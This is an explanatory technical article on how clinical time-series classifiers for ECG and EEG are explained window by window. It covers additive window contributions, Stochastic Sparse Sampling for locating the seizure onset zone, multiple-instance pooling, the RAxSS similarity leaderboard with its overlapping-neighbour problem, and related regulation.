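# Explaining clinical time-series classifiers by segment: how window-level evidence is built, tested and used by clinicians

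## Clinical recordings, window classifiers and the purposes of an explanation

A clinical time-series classifier is a program that takes a signal measured from a patient over time, such as a heart tracing or a night of brain activity, and returns a class: arrhythmia or none, seizure or none, or one of five sleep stages. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a result directly from those parameters, so developers often supply an explanation with the result. For long signals, this is usually an explanation by segment. The software may mark the stretches of signal that drove the result, list other stretches that resemble them, or break the overall score into each stretch's contribution. Judging such an explanation requires some knowledge of the signals and what experts look for in them.

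### The signals and how experts read them

The electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard resting ECG lasts about ten seconds and has twelve leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different electrical angle. Six of them, V1 to V6, come from electrodes across the chest. A normal beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate, and its highest point is usually the R peak. The broader T wave comes last, as the lower chambers recover. Two stretches of the trace also matter for diagnosis. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment is the nearly flat line between the QRS complex and the T wave.

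Cardiologists measure these parts and compare them with written criteria. A PR interval longer than a fifth of a second points to atrioventricular block, a delay in conduction from the upper to the lower chambers. An ST segment above or below the baseline suggests ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A widened QRS complex suggests bundle branch block, a fault in one of the two pathways that carry the impulse through the lower chambers. The complex takes an M shape in V1 and V2 when the right pathway fails, and is broad and notched in V5 and V6 when the left one does. Guidelines specify which part of the beat a clinician should inspect for each of these conditions, as Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Inspection*. This gives ECG researchers an outside standard for explanations, which few other fields have. For rhythm disorders, clinicians look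 instead at the time between beats (the RR intervals), often over a day or more of recording from a portable Holter monitor.

Scalp electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through about twenty electrodes on the head. The signals are tiny, and blinks, chewing and loose electrodes easily obscure them. A neurologist pages through the recording, typically ten seconds at a time, looking for sharp discharges, abnormal slowing, and rhythms that build up and spread as a seizure does. Much of the judgement is relative, because a discharge counts only if it stands out from the patient's own background activity. Experienced readers often disagree about individual discharges.

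Intracranial EEG uses electrodes that surgeons place on or inside the brain, mostly in people whose seizures persist despite medication. Experts examine the recordings by eye to find the seizure onset zone, the region where seizures begin, so that a surgeon can remove it. According to *Stochastic Sparse Sampling* (Mootoo, Díaz-Montiel and colleagues, 2024), the zone has no clinically validated biological marker, and surgical success rates range from 30% to 70%. An explanation of an intracranial EEG classifier therefore can't be checked against a validated marker, as an ECG explanation can be checked against the ST segment.

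An overnight sleep study records EEG, eye movements, muscle tone, airflow, breathing effort and blood oxygen. A technologist divides the night into 30-second epochs, labels each as wakefulness, one of three stages of non-REM sleep, or REM sleep, and marks events such as pauses in breathing. In intensive care, monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen continuously, though the patient's chart may include only one value an hour. Staff look at trends in several signals together and interpret them using information that the signals don't contain. For example, a fall in blood pressure just after a sedative means something different from the same fall a day after surgery.

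### Cutting a recording into windows

These recordings differ greatly in length, while many neural networks accept only inputs of one fixed size. A developer can pad short recordings, shorten long ones or resample them all. A developer can also slide a window of fixed length along the recording and classify each window separately. The stride is the step between the starts of successive windows. A recording of length T, with windows of length L and stride s, yields (T − L)/s + 1 windows, rounded down. Ten minutes of EEG with ten-second windows and a five-second stride gives 119 windows, and each shares half its signal with the next.

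The model returns a window score for each, the probability that it gives to the class in question, and a further rule combines the window scores into one score for the recording. A common rule is a weighted average:

recording score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the window scores and w₁ to wₙ are weights that sum to 1. Equal weights give the plain mean. Other systems take the highest window score or pass all the scores to a second model.

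The choice matters a good deal for brief events. A half-minute seizure completely fills only five of the 119 windows above. If those five score 0.95 and the others 0.05, the mean is about 0.09 and the maximum is 0.95. The mean suits conditions that leave traces throughout a recording. When one episode is enough to establish the condition, the maximum is more suitable, but a single burst of artefact can then decide the result.

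Mootoo and colleagues, for example, classify the signal from each intracranial electrode as coming from inside or outside the seizure onset zone. During training, they draw windows at random, taking more from longer signals, and compare each signal's average window score with the expert's label. To classify a new signal, they score every window, correct the scores for over- or underconfidence, and average them.

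Two measures describe how well such a classifier performs. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases the classifier flags).

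On data pooled across medical centres, Mootoo and colleagues' window-based network reached an F1 of 0.76 and an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 and 0.79 for the same type of network applied to whole signals. At one of the centres, the whole-signal network had the slightly higher AUC, 0.70 against 0.69. Working window by window seems to have lost little accuracy on this task, and it improved most measures.

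When an expert labels only the whole signal, training compares that label with the average of the window scores and never tests the score of any single window against a label. A high window score therefore means that the window pushes the signal's classification towards the label, but an expert may find nothing abnormal there. In sleep staging, technologists label every 30-second epoch, so anyone can check a window score against their label. Whatever the labels, a model that scores each window independently cannot use a pattern longer than a window, such as a heart rate that drifts over an hour, and no explanation of its window scores can reveal such a pattern.

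### Built-in and post-hoc, faithful and plausible

Some explanations are built in: they consist of quantities the model used to reach its result. If the recording's score is a weighted average of window scores, each window's weight multiplied by its score is one term of the calculation, and a chart of those terms shows how the recording's score was calculated. A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate procedure on a finished model that was not designed to provide one. Many of these procedures produce an attribution, which is a number for each time point, window or channel, and draw it over the signal as a saliency map.

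The same system often needs both. Mootoo and colleagues argue for built-in interpretability, and their window scores supply it down to the level of the window. Inside the window sits an ordinary neural network, and the question of why this window scored 0.9 is as open as it would be for any other model. (Their abstract describes the resulting pictures as "post-hoc insights", so published labels are not a safe guide.)

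Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician expects to see. The two are easy to confuse because a person inspecting a map can judge only its plausibility.

A baseline in the study by Gumpfer and colleagues shows how much they can differ. The researchers trained one network for each of four conditions on a public ECG collection, then measured what share of a map's total weight fell on the part of the beat that guidelines single out. One of the maps they scored used no model and gave each point a weight equal to the size of the signal there. They also scored a random map to show what chance alone would achieve.

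| Condition | Part of the beat in the guidelines | Weight on that part, signal-only map | Weight on that part, random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex | 60.7% | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex | 46.5% | 31.9% |
| Ischaemia | ST segment | 35.1% | 38.1% |
| Atrioventricular block | PR interval | 12.2% | 34.0% |

The map carries no information about the network, and would stay the same if an untrained network replaced the trained one. For right bundle branch block, a cardiologist would probably still approve of it, because it highlights the QRS complex, where they would have looked. It does so because the QRS complex is tall. For atrioventricular block, where the evidence lies in a low stretch of the tracing, the same method does far worse than chance.

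An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the electrical hum of the machine in a hospital's cardiac ward, where most patients are ill. A faithful map would mark stretches of hum. A cardiologist would find this map implausible, but it would be very useful because it would reveal that the network relies on the hum. Gumpfer and colleagues state that their scores measure plausibility against the guidelines, not faithfulness.

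### Four purposes and the evidence each needs

People want explanations of a classifier for at least four purposes, and an explanation that is good enough for one can fail another.

A clinician with one patient's result wants to check that prediction. The explanation must be faithful for that recording, since a method that works on average can still fail on a given case. It must also point to a stretch of signal that the clinician can assess in the time available. If the software reports atrial fibrillation and marks a stretch that is plainly muscle artefact, the clinician has grounds to discount the result, provided that the model relied on that stretch. Establishing that clinicians catch more errors this way requires a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the explanation, because tests of faithfulness do not measure clinicians' performance.

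Auditing a model before use means checking whether it generally relies on physiology or on a shortcut such as the hum. A single map is weak evidence because it can't show whether a pattern is typical. Gumpfer and colleagues instead line up many heartbeats, pool their maps and compare the total with the guideline region, and they propose the same procedure for comparing models. However, a poor result could come from the model or from the explanation method. On their ischaemia network, one attribution method put 4.6% of its weight on the ST segment and a modified version put 63.8% there, so the choice of version could determine whether the network passes an audit. An audit therefore needs evidence that the method is faithful before its maps can count for or against the model.

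Teaching and discovery both use the model to learn about the disease. For teaching, the map has to be medically correct, but faithfulness hardly matters. A picture that highlights the M-shaped QRS complex serves a student well even if it misrepresents how the network works. Discovery is much more demanding. Mootoo and colleagues hope that window scores might help identify new markers of the seizure onset zone. Plausibility is of little help there, since experts do not yet look for these markers. A faithful map could supply a candidate, but the model may have learned a coincidental pattern in its training data, so researchers would still have to find the pattern in new patients at other hospitals and show that it predicts surgical outcome.

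The remaining purpose is to show a regulator or a patient the basis of a result. A regulator decides about a product, so its intended purpose, training data, measured accuracy and known failures are more useful than one patient's saliency map. A patient is more likely to ask what part the software played in a decision and what in the recording led to it. Explanations for patients need evidence that patients understand them correctly.

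Neither US nor EU law requires a full account of a prediction. In the United States, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets all four criteria that the Food and Drug Administration interprets in non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January (FDA, 2026). One criterion is that a health professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Another is that the software does not analyse a signal or a pattern from a signal acquisition system, such as ECG leads and their electronics. A classifier of physiological signals is therefore still a device, however well it shows the basis of its output. FDA's examples include software that detects arrhythmias in an ECG waveform, diagnoses sleep apnoea from breathing patterns, or raises an alert from hourly oximetry and heart rate. In the European Union, AI in medical devices of class IIa and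 above, which normally include diagnostic software, meets the AI Act's conditions for a high-risk system, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025). The transparency rule, in the European Commission's *Article 13* text, requires that deployers can interpret such a system's output and use it appropriately. It prescribes no form of explanation, and the instructions must describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable". For AI in products under EU safety law, these duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, as the European Parliament records. A new clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit the duties where product law already protects people equally well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify how. The Act's individual right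 to an explanation, in the European Commission's *Article 86* text, covers only systems on a separate list of uses, Annex III, so a patient does not gain it merely because a high-risk medical device analysed their ECG.

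## Writing the recording's score as a sum of window contributions

A recording-level score is additive if it is a weighted average over the recording's windows, because the windows' contributions then add up to it exactly. Stochastic Sparse Sampling, which Mootoo and colleagues developed for intracranial EEG, produces such a score.

### Sampling, scoring, calibrating and averaging

Training starts by cutting every signal into windows of one length and putting them all in a single pool. The program draws a batch of B windows at random and does not return them until the pool is empty, so the network sees each window once per pass through the data. A long signal has more windows in the pool and therefore supplies more of the batch. If signal i has length Tᵢ, the chance that a given draw comes from it is about

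pᵢ = Tᵢ / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

and it supplies B × pᵢ windows on average. A 20-minute signal supplies about twice as many as a ten-minute one.

In the experiments, each window was scored by PatchTST, a transformer that reads a signal as a row of short patches. For each signal, the program averages the scores of only the windows in the current batch and compares the result with the signal's label, so batch size affects what the network learns from. In a batch of 128 windows drawn from hundreds of signals, most signals supply one window or none, so the network effectively learns to predict a signal's label from a single window. The AUC on data pooled across centres was 0.81 with batches of 128 and 0.80 with batches of 8,192, so averaging during training seems to matter little on this task.

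For a new signal, the program calibrates every window score before averaging, so that about 70% of the windows scoring about 0.7 should belong to the class. Mootoo and colleagues tried two calibration methods. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels, so a higher raw score can't receive a lower calibrated score, though different raw scores can receive the same one. Venn-Abers prediction fits two such curves, one with the new window labelled positive and one with it labelled negative. These curves give the window probabilities p₁ and p₀ respectively, and the calibrated score is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

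Both methods need a label for every window, but only the whole signal is labelled, so each window gets the signal's label. A calibrated score of 0.7 therefore means that about 70% of windows with such scores came from electrodes in the seizure onset zone, not that this window has a 70% chance of containing abnormal activity.

The weights in the final average are never negative and sum to 1, so the average is a convex combination. The recording's score therefore lies between its lowest and highest window scores, and the class probabilities still sum to 1. Mootoo and colleagues give each of the n windows the weight 1/n, but their formula also allows unequal weights. *RAxSS* (Javadov, Garibov and colleagues, 2025) bases each weight on how closely the window resembles others in the same recording. Whatever the weights, a chart of contributions has to use the calibrated scores for its bars to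 add up to the recording's score.

### How well the method finds the seizure onset zone

The test data, the Epilepsy iEEG Multicenter Dataset, come from Johns Hopkins Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the University of Maryland Medical Center and the University of Miami's Jackson Memorial Hospital. Experts had marked the onset zone in only 24 patients: three at Johns Hopkins, eleven at NIH, nine at Maryland and one at Miami. The dataset has about 7,600 signals, each from one electrode, and about 9% of the signals come from inside the onset zone.

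Mootoo and colleagues discarded most of the signals from outside the zone to make the classes equal in size, and split the rest at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. One appendix implies that roughly 1,360 signals remained after balancing, while another gives 596. Splitting by signal means that electrodes from the same patient can appear in both training and test data, which probably inflates the pooled result. In a second experiment they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, which rules out that overlap.

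| Test data | F1 | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centres pooled | 0.76 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Johns Hopkins, unseen in training | 0.70 | 0.66 | 58% |
| NIH, unseen in training | 0.65 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Maryland, unseen in training | 0.72 | 0.80 | 72% |

The F1 scores make performance look better than it is. When half the test signals are positive, a classifier that flags every electrode has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The NIH result is below 0.67 and the Johns Hopkins result is barely above it. In practice, where perhaps one signal in eleven comes from the zone, precision would be much lower.

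AUC does not depend on the balance of classes, so it is a fairer measure. PatchTST applied to one long stretch of each signal had AUCs of 0.53, 0.48 and 0.53 at the three unseen centres, no better than chance. The window-based version clearly transfers better, though PatchTST was at a disadvantage because the researchers kept only the beginning of signals that were too long for it. The closest competitors were networks that accept signals of any length, and their best AUCs were 0.58, 0.58 and 0.76. Stochastic Sparse Sampling beat them too, but an AUC of 0.61 or 0.66 is weak support for a decision about removing brain tissue. A model trained and tested within Johns Hopkins reached 0.89. With three annotated patients there, either figure could depend heavily on who they were.

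Javadov and colleagues reran the method and reproduced the pooled result, with an AUC of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.74. The AUC had a standard deviation of 0.07 across their five training runs, which differed only in the random starting point. That spread makes it hard to draw conclusions from small differences, including those that Mootoo and colleagues report for window length and calibration.

Window length determines how precisely an explanation can locate evidence in a recording. The researchers first shortened each signal by averaging overlapping groups of 24 values, moving 12 values at a time, so a window of 1,024 values covers about 12 seconds of a signal recorded at 1,000 Hz. In the Maryland recordings made at 250 Hz, the same window covers 49 seconds. Windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 values gave AUCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.77, and F1 scores of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73, with standard deviations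 between 0.01 and 0.05. The longest windows may be worse. Halving the length from 1,024 to 512 did not measurably reduce performance, which is a reason to choose the shorter window when a narrower location is needed.

Without calibration, the F1 was 0.73 and the AUC was 0.78. Each calibration method raised them to 0.76 and 0.80. Mootoo and colleagues call the effect significant, but the F1 without calibration varied by 0.07 between runs, so five runs are too few to confirm it.

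*Omni-iEEG* (2026) makes a larger test possible, with 178 hours of recordings from 302 patients. A conference abstract on the dataset reports that the recordings come from eight centres and that 232 patients have an annotated onset zone. Experts also marked more than 36,000 high-frequency oscillations, which are brief bursts above roughly 80 Hz that may mark the onset zone. Researchers could use these annotations to check whether high-scoring windows contain known abnormal events. Stochastic Sparse Sampling would first need data with finer time resolution, because its averaging step leaves about 83 values per second, too few to represent any rhythm faster than about 42 Hz.

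### Which windows count for the class and which against

Suppose a signal has four windows with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a weight of one quarter. The average is 0.40, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would label the electrode as outside the zone.

| Window | Score | Contribution | Contribution measured from 0.5 | Fall in the average if the window is removed |
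|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.225 | +0.100 | +0.167 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.050 | −0.075 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.075 | −0.050 | −0.033 |
| 4 | 0.2 | +0.050 | −0.075 | −0.067 |
| Total | | 0.400 | −0.100 | 0 |

The plain contributions add up correctly but are misleading. Windows 2 and 4 each add 0.05 to the onset-zone score, although a score of 0.2 is evidence that the electrode lies outside the zone. Because probabilities and weights cannot be negative, no window can appear to count against the class. A clinician looking at a chart of these contributions would see four bars pointing the same way even though the result is negative.

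Measuring from a neutral score r corrects this. Each window then contributes w(p − r). Because the weights sum to 1, the contributions add up to the recording's score minus r. With r = 0.5, window 1 counts for the class and the other three count against it, and the contributions total 0.40 − 0.5 = −0.10.

The neutral score should be the score of a window that carries no information about the class, which is roughly the share of positive windows in the calibration data. Mootoo and colleagues balanced their classes, so 0.5 is about right. For a model calibrated on data with 9% positives, the neutral score would be 0.09, and a window that scored 0.2 would count in favour of the positive class. Changing r can reverse the direction of a bar, so software that colours windows as for or against needs to show which value it uses.

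The last column of the table shows how much the average would change if the window were missing. Removing window 1 leaves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, whose average is 0.233, a fall of 0.167. This differs from both 0.225 and 0.100 because removing one window from an average also raises the weight of those that remain. A contribution is one window's share of the total, so it should not be presented as the effect of deleting the window.

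### Dilution, the maximum and learned weights

Learning from labels on whole signals, without labels on their windows, is called multiple-instance learning. The signal is a "bag" and its windows are "instances". The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. In *TimeMIL*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write this for a series whose time points have hidden labels y₁ to y_T, each 0 or 1: the series is negative if y₁ + … + y_T = 0, and positive otherwise.

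A plain average departs from that assumption, and the dilution that affected the half-minute seizure earlier becomes severe over long recordings. An hour contains 360 ten-second windows. If one scores 1.0 and the other 359 score 0.05, the average is

(1.0 + 359 × 0.05) / 360 ≈ 0.053

compared with 0.050 for an hour in which nothing happened. Lowering the decision threshold would not help much, because the background scores of two healthy patients could easily differ by more than 0.003. The window that contains the entire event accounts for about 5% of the recording's score. A chart of contributions would still show it as the tallest bar, above a score that reports nothing unusual.

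Taking the maximum gives 1.0 and follows the standard assumption exactly, but the risk of a false alarm from artefacts grows with the length of the recording. If each normal window has a 1% chance of a high score from some artefact, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45% in ten minutes of normal signal and 97% in an hour. The explanation also includes only one window, so a second seizure in the same hour contributes nothing. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the separate steps of an AI system's reasoning, adds that giving one instance all the credit can make training unstable.

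Weights that the network learns fall between these extremes. In the hour above, the event window would need about 320 times the weight of each other window to raise the recording's score to 0.5. An attention mechanism, a small network that assigns a weight to each window, can in principle produce such a ratio. How these weights are used to calculate the score determines what a reader can learn from them.

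In the usual design, the program multiplies each instance's features by the instance's weight, adds the results and classifies the total. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, use microscope slides of tissue to show why a map of those weights explains the classification poorly. A benign patch that resembles cancer may receive a high weight because it is useful evidence against cancer, and the map would highlight it as it would a tumour. They instead score each weighted patch separately for each class and add the scores, so every patch makes a positive or negative contribution to each class.

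They also prove that these contributions are proportional to Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each part with its average effect over all possible combinations of the others. The proof treats each patch's contribution as fixed. If the weights must sum to 1, removing one patch changes the weights of the others, as in the four-window example, and the result no longer describes what the model would do without that patch.

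Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, brought this approach to time series in general. They treat every time point as an instance. In their preferred version, one part of the network gives time point j a weight aⱼ between 0 and 1, another part independently gives it a class score ŷⱼ, and the score for a series of t points is

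(a₁ŷ₁ + a₂ŷ₂ + … + aₜŷₜ) / t

A point needs both a high weight and a strong class score to matter. The class scores are logits. For two classes, these correspond to ln(p / (1 − p)) and are zero at a probability of 0.5, so evidence against a class is negative without any adjustment. The four windows in the earlier example would have logits of +2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and −1.39. Their average is −0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41. With several classes, a window can make seizure less likely despite contributing positively to its logit, for example by adding 1 to the seizure logit and 2 to the artefact logit.

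The built-in explanation did not reduce accuracy. Across 85 public datasets and three types of network, replacing ordinary averaging with this formula changed mean accuracy from 0.841 to 0.846. In one dataset, the model had to recognise household appliances from their electricity use, and the contributions showed that brief spikes in power lowered the score for "washing machine".

Early and colleagues still divide by the length of the series, so dilution remains. Rehman and Mondal (2026) make that criticism in *SEA-Net* and propose averaging only the highest contributions. They tested this on synthetic web-traffic data in which the position of each informative pattern is known. They measured how well the contributions ranked the right time points, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Averaging all contributions scored 0.722 and averaging the top tenth scored 0.755, but averaging the top twentieth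 did worse than that. Each result comes from a single training run. For the hour with one ten-second event, averaging the top tenth would still give a score of only 0.076, and averaging the top hundredth would give 0.29. The fraction therefore has to suit the length of the event, which the developer may not know. Rehman and Mondal also offer weights that sum to 1, which makes scores from series of different lengths easier to compare.

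Evidence from clinical EEG is less favourable to learned weights. In *Rethinking EEG-Based Disease Diagnosis*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on dementia, depression and Parkinson's disease datasets, using five networks on each of the three. The simplest method trained on one-second windows with inherited labels and combined the windows' predictions by vote. Early and colleagues' method was more accurate than the vote in ten of the fifteen comparisons, while Javed and colleagues' method was more accurate in only five.

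The likely reason is a shortage of patients. The datasets contain tens of thousands of windows from 31 to 88 people, and a method that learns only from whole-recording labels has one label per person. On the dementia data, training on an eighth of the patients lowered accuracy by 14.5 percentage points for a standard attention method and by 8.2 points for voting. Keeping all the patients but only a tenth of each person's windows lowered it by 2.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. With 24 annotated patients, Mootoo and colleagues' choice of equal weights looks reasonable.

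### What the sum leaves unexplained

Inherited labels limit what a high window score can mean. For example, a tenth of the windows from onset-zone electrodes might contain a distinctive discharge, while their other windows look normal and electrodes elsewhere never show the discharge. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of windows from both groups would give a score of 1 to windows with the discharge and 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47 to normal-looking windows, which come from both groups almost equally often. Onset-zone signals would then average 0.53 and other signals 0.47. The classifier would depend on this gap of about 0.05, and most of each sum would come from windows that carry almost no information about the electrode.

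Real recordings seem to contain many such windows. Ma and colleagues ranked each person's windows by learned weight and trained new classifiers on part of the dementia data. Accuracy was 61% with the 100 highest-ranked windows per person, 50% with the 100 lowest-ranked, and 56% with every window, so adding the remaining windows to the top 100 lowered accuracy. The experiment shows that inherited labels are more useful for some windows than for others. It can't show which windows a neurologist would call abnormal, because nobody labelled them individually.

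The sum also ignores the order of the windows, so a rhythm that builds up over a minute gets the same score as the same windows in reverse. Chen and colleagues address this by letting instances exchange information, along with their positions, before pooling. Their classifier outperformed 26 others on 28 datasets. But an instance's features then depend partly on the rest of the recording, so a reader can no longer attribute its influence to that stretch of signal alone. Stochastic Sparse Sampling forgoes this exchange and keeps its contributions strictly local.

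For this task, losing the comparison between electrodes may matter more. An expert looks for the electrodes that change first when a seizure starts. Mootoo and colleagues classify each electrode separately, partly because the number and placement of electrodes vary between patients. As a result, no window score can reflect that one electrode changed two seconds before its neighbour.

The sum may show that a 12-second window contributed +0.10, but that window could include a spike, a burst of fast activity and a movement artefact, and the network could have relied on any of them. Mootoo and colleagues observe that high scores tend to coincide with spikes and with rises in amplitude or frequency, and they call for a rigorous study of this relationship. One alternative is to replace the network with a model that people can read. In *MIHT*, Esteban, Zafra and Ventura (2026) classify series of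 varying length with a compact decision tree built on segments of the signal, and report better results than 11 other methods on 28 public datasets. A developer who keeps the network needs a post-hoc attribution method to estimate which parts of the window it relied on.

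## Ranking similar segments within the same recording

A high contribution directs a clinician to one stretch of signal, and an obvious next step is to check whether the same pattern occurs elsewhere in the recording. RAxSS, which Javadov and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, provides a similarity leaderboard, a ranked list of the windows from the same electrode's signal that most resemble the one in question. The method also weights windows by these similarities when averaging over the recording, so windows with close matches count more and unusual windows count less.

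### From similarities to weights

RAxSS samples and scores windows in the same way as Stochastic Sparse Sampling. It then compares each window's signal values with those of other windows in the recording and keeps the ten closest matches. The measure is either cosine similarity or the Pearson correlation, which for two windows x and y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the windows' mean values, and the sums run over all positions in a window. A correlation of 1 means the windows have the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Cosine similarity uses the same formula but doesn't subtract the means.

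The average of the ten similarities is the window's support:

s̄ₖ = (sₖ₁ + sₖ₂ + … + sₖ₁₀) / 10

A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, converts the supports into weights:

αₖ = exp(s̄ₖ / τ) / (exp(s̄₁ / τ) + … + exp(s̄ₙ / τ))

The recording's score is then the sum α₁p₁ + … + αₙpₙ, so software can still chart each window's contribution. A clinician can go from this score to the windows that contributed most, and open each one to see its ten matches with their timestamps and similarities. Javadov and colleagues call this "an explicit evidence trail".

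The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how unequal the weights are. Dividing one weight by another gives

αⱼ / αₖ = exp((s̄ⱼ − s̄ₖ) / τ)

If the supports for two windows differ by 0.4, the better-supported window gets 1.5 times the weight of the other at temperature τ = 1, 7.4 times at τ = 0.2, and 55 times at τ = 0.1. The choice of temperature therefore matters as much as the similarities do, but Javadov and colleagues require only that τ be positive in their published table of settings.

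The retrieval step comes from forecasting. In *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) search a series for the past stretches that correlate best with the latest one. They average what followed each stretch, using softmax weights with a temperature of 0.1, and feed the result into the forecast. RAxSS uses only the similarities of the retrieved windows, which affect the weights.

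Han and colleagues chose the Pearson correlation because it ignores differences in scale and offset, which helps when only the direction of a trend matters. But in EEG, amplitude is part of the evidence. A quiet background rhythm and a seizure discharge with ten times its amplitude correlate perfectly if they have the same shape, so each could appear at the top of the other's similarity ranking.

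### What the monotonicity argument proves

Javadov and colleagues argue that the leaderboard is faithful because a closer match gives a window more support, and its weight always increases with its support. They are right about the weight. With the other supports fixed, a window's weight rises with its support at a rate of αₖ(1 − αₖ)/τ, which is positive whenever the recording has more than one window. The leaderboard also lists the same similarities that the model used, so it is a built-in explanation of the weight.

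A window's contribution, however, is its weight multiplied by its score, and the leaderboard explains only the weight. The network scores each window without access to its neighbours, so two windows with equally good leaderboards can score 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one would change every window score without affecting the leaderboards, because the program computes similarity from the signal itself. A clinician who sees a suspicious window above ten close matches could easily mistake the matches for evidence of disease.

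More support for a window can push the recording away from the class. The recording's score ŷ changes with the support of window k at a rate of αₖ(pₖ − ŷ)/τ, which is negative when the window's own score pₖ is below ŷ. Finding better matches for a normal-looking window therefore lowers the recording's score.

The list also only partly explains the weight, because the weight depends on how the window's support compares with the rest of the recording. A window with a support of 0.8 gets more than an equal share of the weight if the other windows have supports of 0.5, and less if they have 0.9. Software that shows a leaderboard therefore needs to show that comparison too. The order of the list has no effect, because the average treats all ten matches alike. One perfect match and nine at 0.4 give a support of 0.46, and so do ten matches at 0.46, although a clinician would probably find the first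 list more persuasive.

### Neighbours that are almost the same window

RAxSS uses windows of 1,024 values with a stride of 5 and allows a window's neighbours to overlap it. The next window along shares 1,019 of its 1,024 values, or 99.5%. Except near the ends of the recording, every window has ten possible neighbours, five on each side, that each share at least 97.6% of its values. A typical window overlaps 408 others.

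Windows that share samples can still have a low correlation, because the formula compares values by position. Shifting a window by five values pairs each value with the one five places later. The correlation is therefore close to the signal's autocorrelation, which is its correlation with a delayed copy of itself. For a steady rhythm of f cycles per second and a shift of d seconds, this is approximately cos(2πfd).

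In a signal with 1,000 values per second, shifting a window of a 2 Hz slow wave by 5 to 25 milliseconds gives correlations with the original from 0.998 down to 0.951. The ten nearest windows have an average correlation of 0.98, so the window would have a support of at least 0.98 even if nothing like it occurred anywhere else in the recording. Its leaderboard would contain ten timestamps within a twentieth of a second.

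The exact time scale of RAxSS is uncertain because its settings include the 24-value averaging that Mootoo and colleagues used but list the step as −1, apparently a placeholder. If the step was again 12, a stride of 5 covers 60 milliseconds of a 1,000 Hz recording, and the ten nearest windows lie within 0.3 seconds. A fast rhythm could change completely in that time, but a regular one would match itself a cycle or two later, when the windows still overlap heavily. In either case, support could be high because the signal is smooth or regular over a fraction of a second, whether or not the pattern returns later.

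Overlap may also make the weights almost equal. If every window has near-copies beside it, all supports will be close to 1. With supports between 0.95 and 0.99, the largest weight is 4% greater than the smallest at τ = 1, and 49% greater at τ = 0.1. RAxSS would then produce nearly the same recording scores as a plain average. The distribution of support values in the test recordings would show whether this happened.

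### Exclusion zones

Researchers who search for repeated patterns in time series have long known about this problem. They often use the matrix profile, which records the distance from each window in a series to its nearest match elsewhere in the series. The distance is usually measured after rescaling both windows to the same mean and spread, and it ranks matches in the same order as the Pearson correlation. Unless adjacent windows are excluded, a window's nearest match is nearly always one of them. Researchers call this a trivial match, and *Finding Motif Sets in Time Series* (2014) describes pattern detection as meaningless if it allows such matches.

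The remedy is an exclusion zone around each window. *MOMENTI* (2025) defines two windows that start at positions u and v as a trivial match if |u − v| ≤ ε, where ε is usually a fraction of the window length. In STUMPY, a widely used software library, the default is a quarter of the window, while the older STAMP algorithm used half. *Finding Motif Sets in Time Series* forbids any overlap. For the windows in RAxSS, these rules have quite different effects:

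| Exclusion rule | Closest permitted start | Samples shared with the original window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 values away | 99.5% |
| Quarter of a window | 260 values away | 74.6% |
| Half a window | 515 values away | 49.7% |
| No overlap | 1,025 values away | 0% |

The default zone would still admit neighbours that share three-quarters of their samples. Banning overlap is easiest to interpret for a clinician who wants to know whether a pattern recurs, because every match then comes from a different part of the recording. Those matches can still belong to the same event, since a 30-second seizure spans more than two 12-second windows and one part of it can match another. To count separate seizures, the zone would have to be at least as long as a seizure.

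A ranked list of matches also needs an exclusion zone around every match it accepts. Suppose a discharge occurs twice, an hour apart. If the program excludes only windows near the first discharge, ten overlapping windows around the second can fill the list, and the clinician sees one recurrence as ten matches. Yeh (2026), in *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, gives an efficient way to avoid this. The program selects a limited set of the closest candidates and sorts them by distance. It then goes down the list until it has k matches, skipping any candidate that starts too close to one already accepted. Yeh sets the exclusion zone at half a window.

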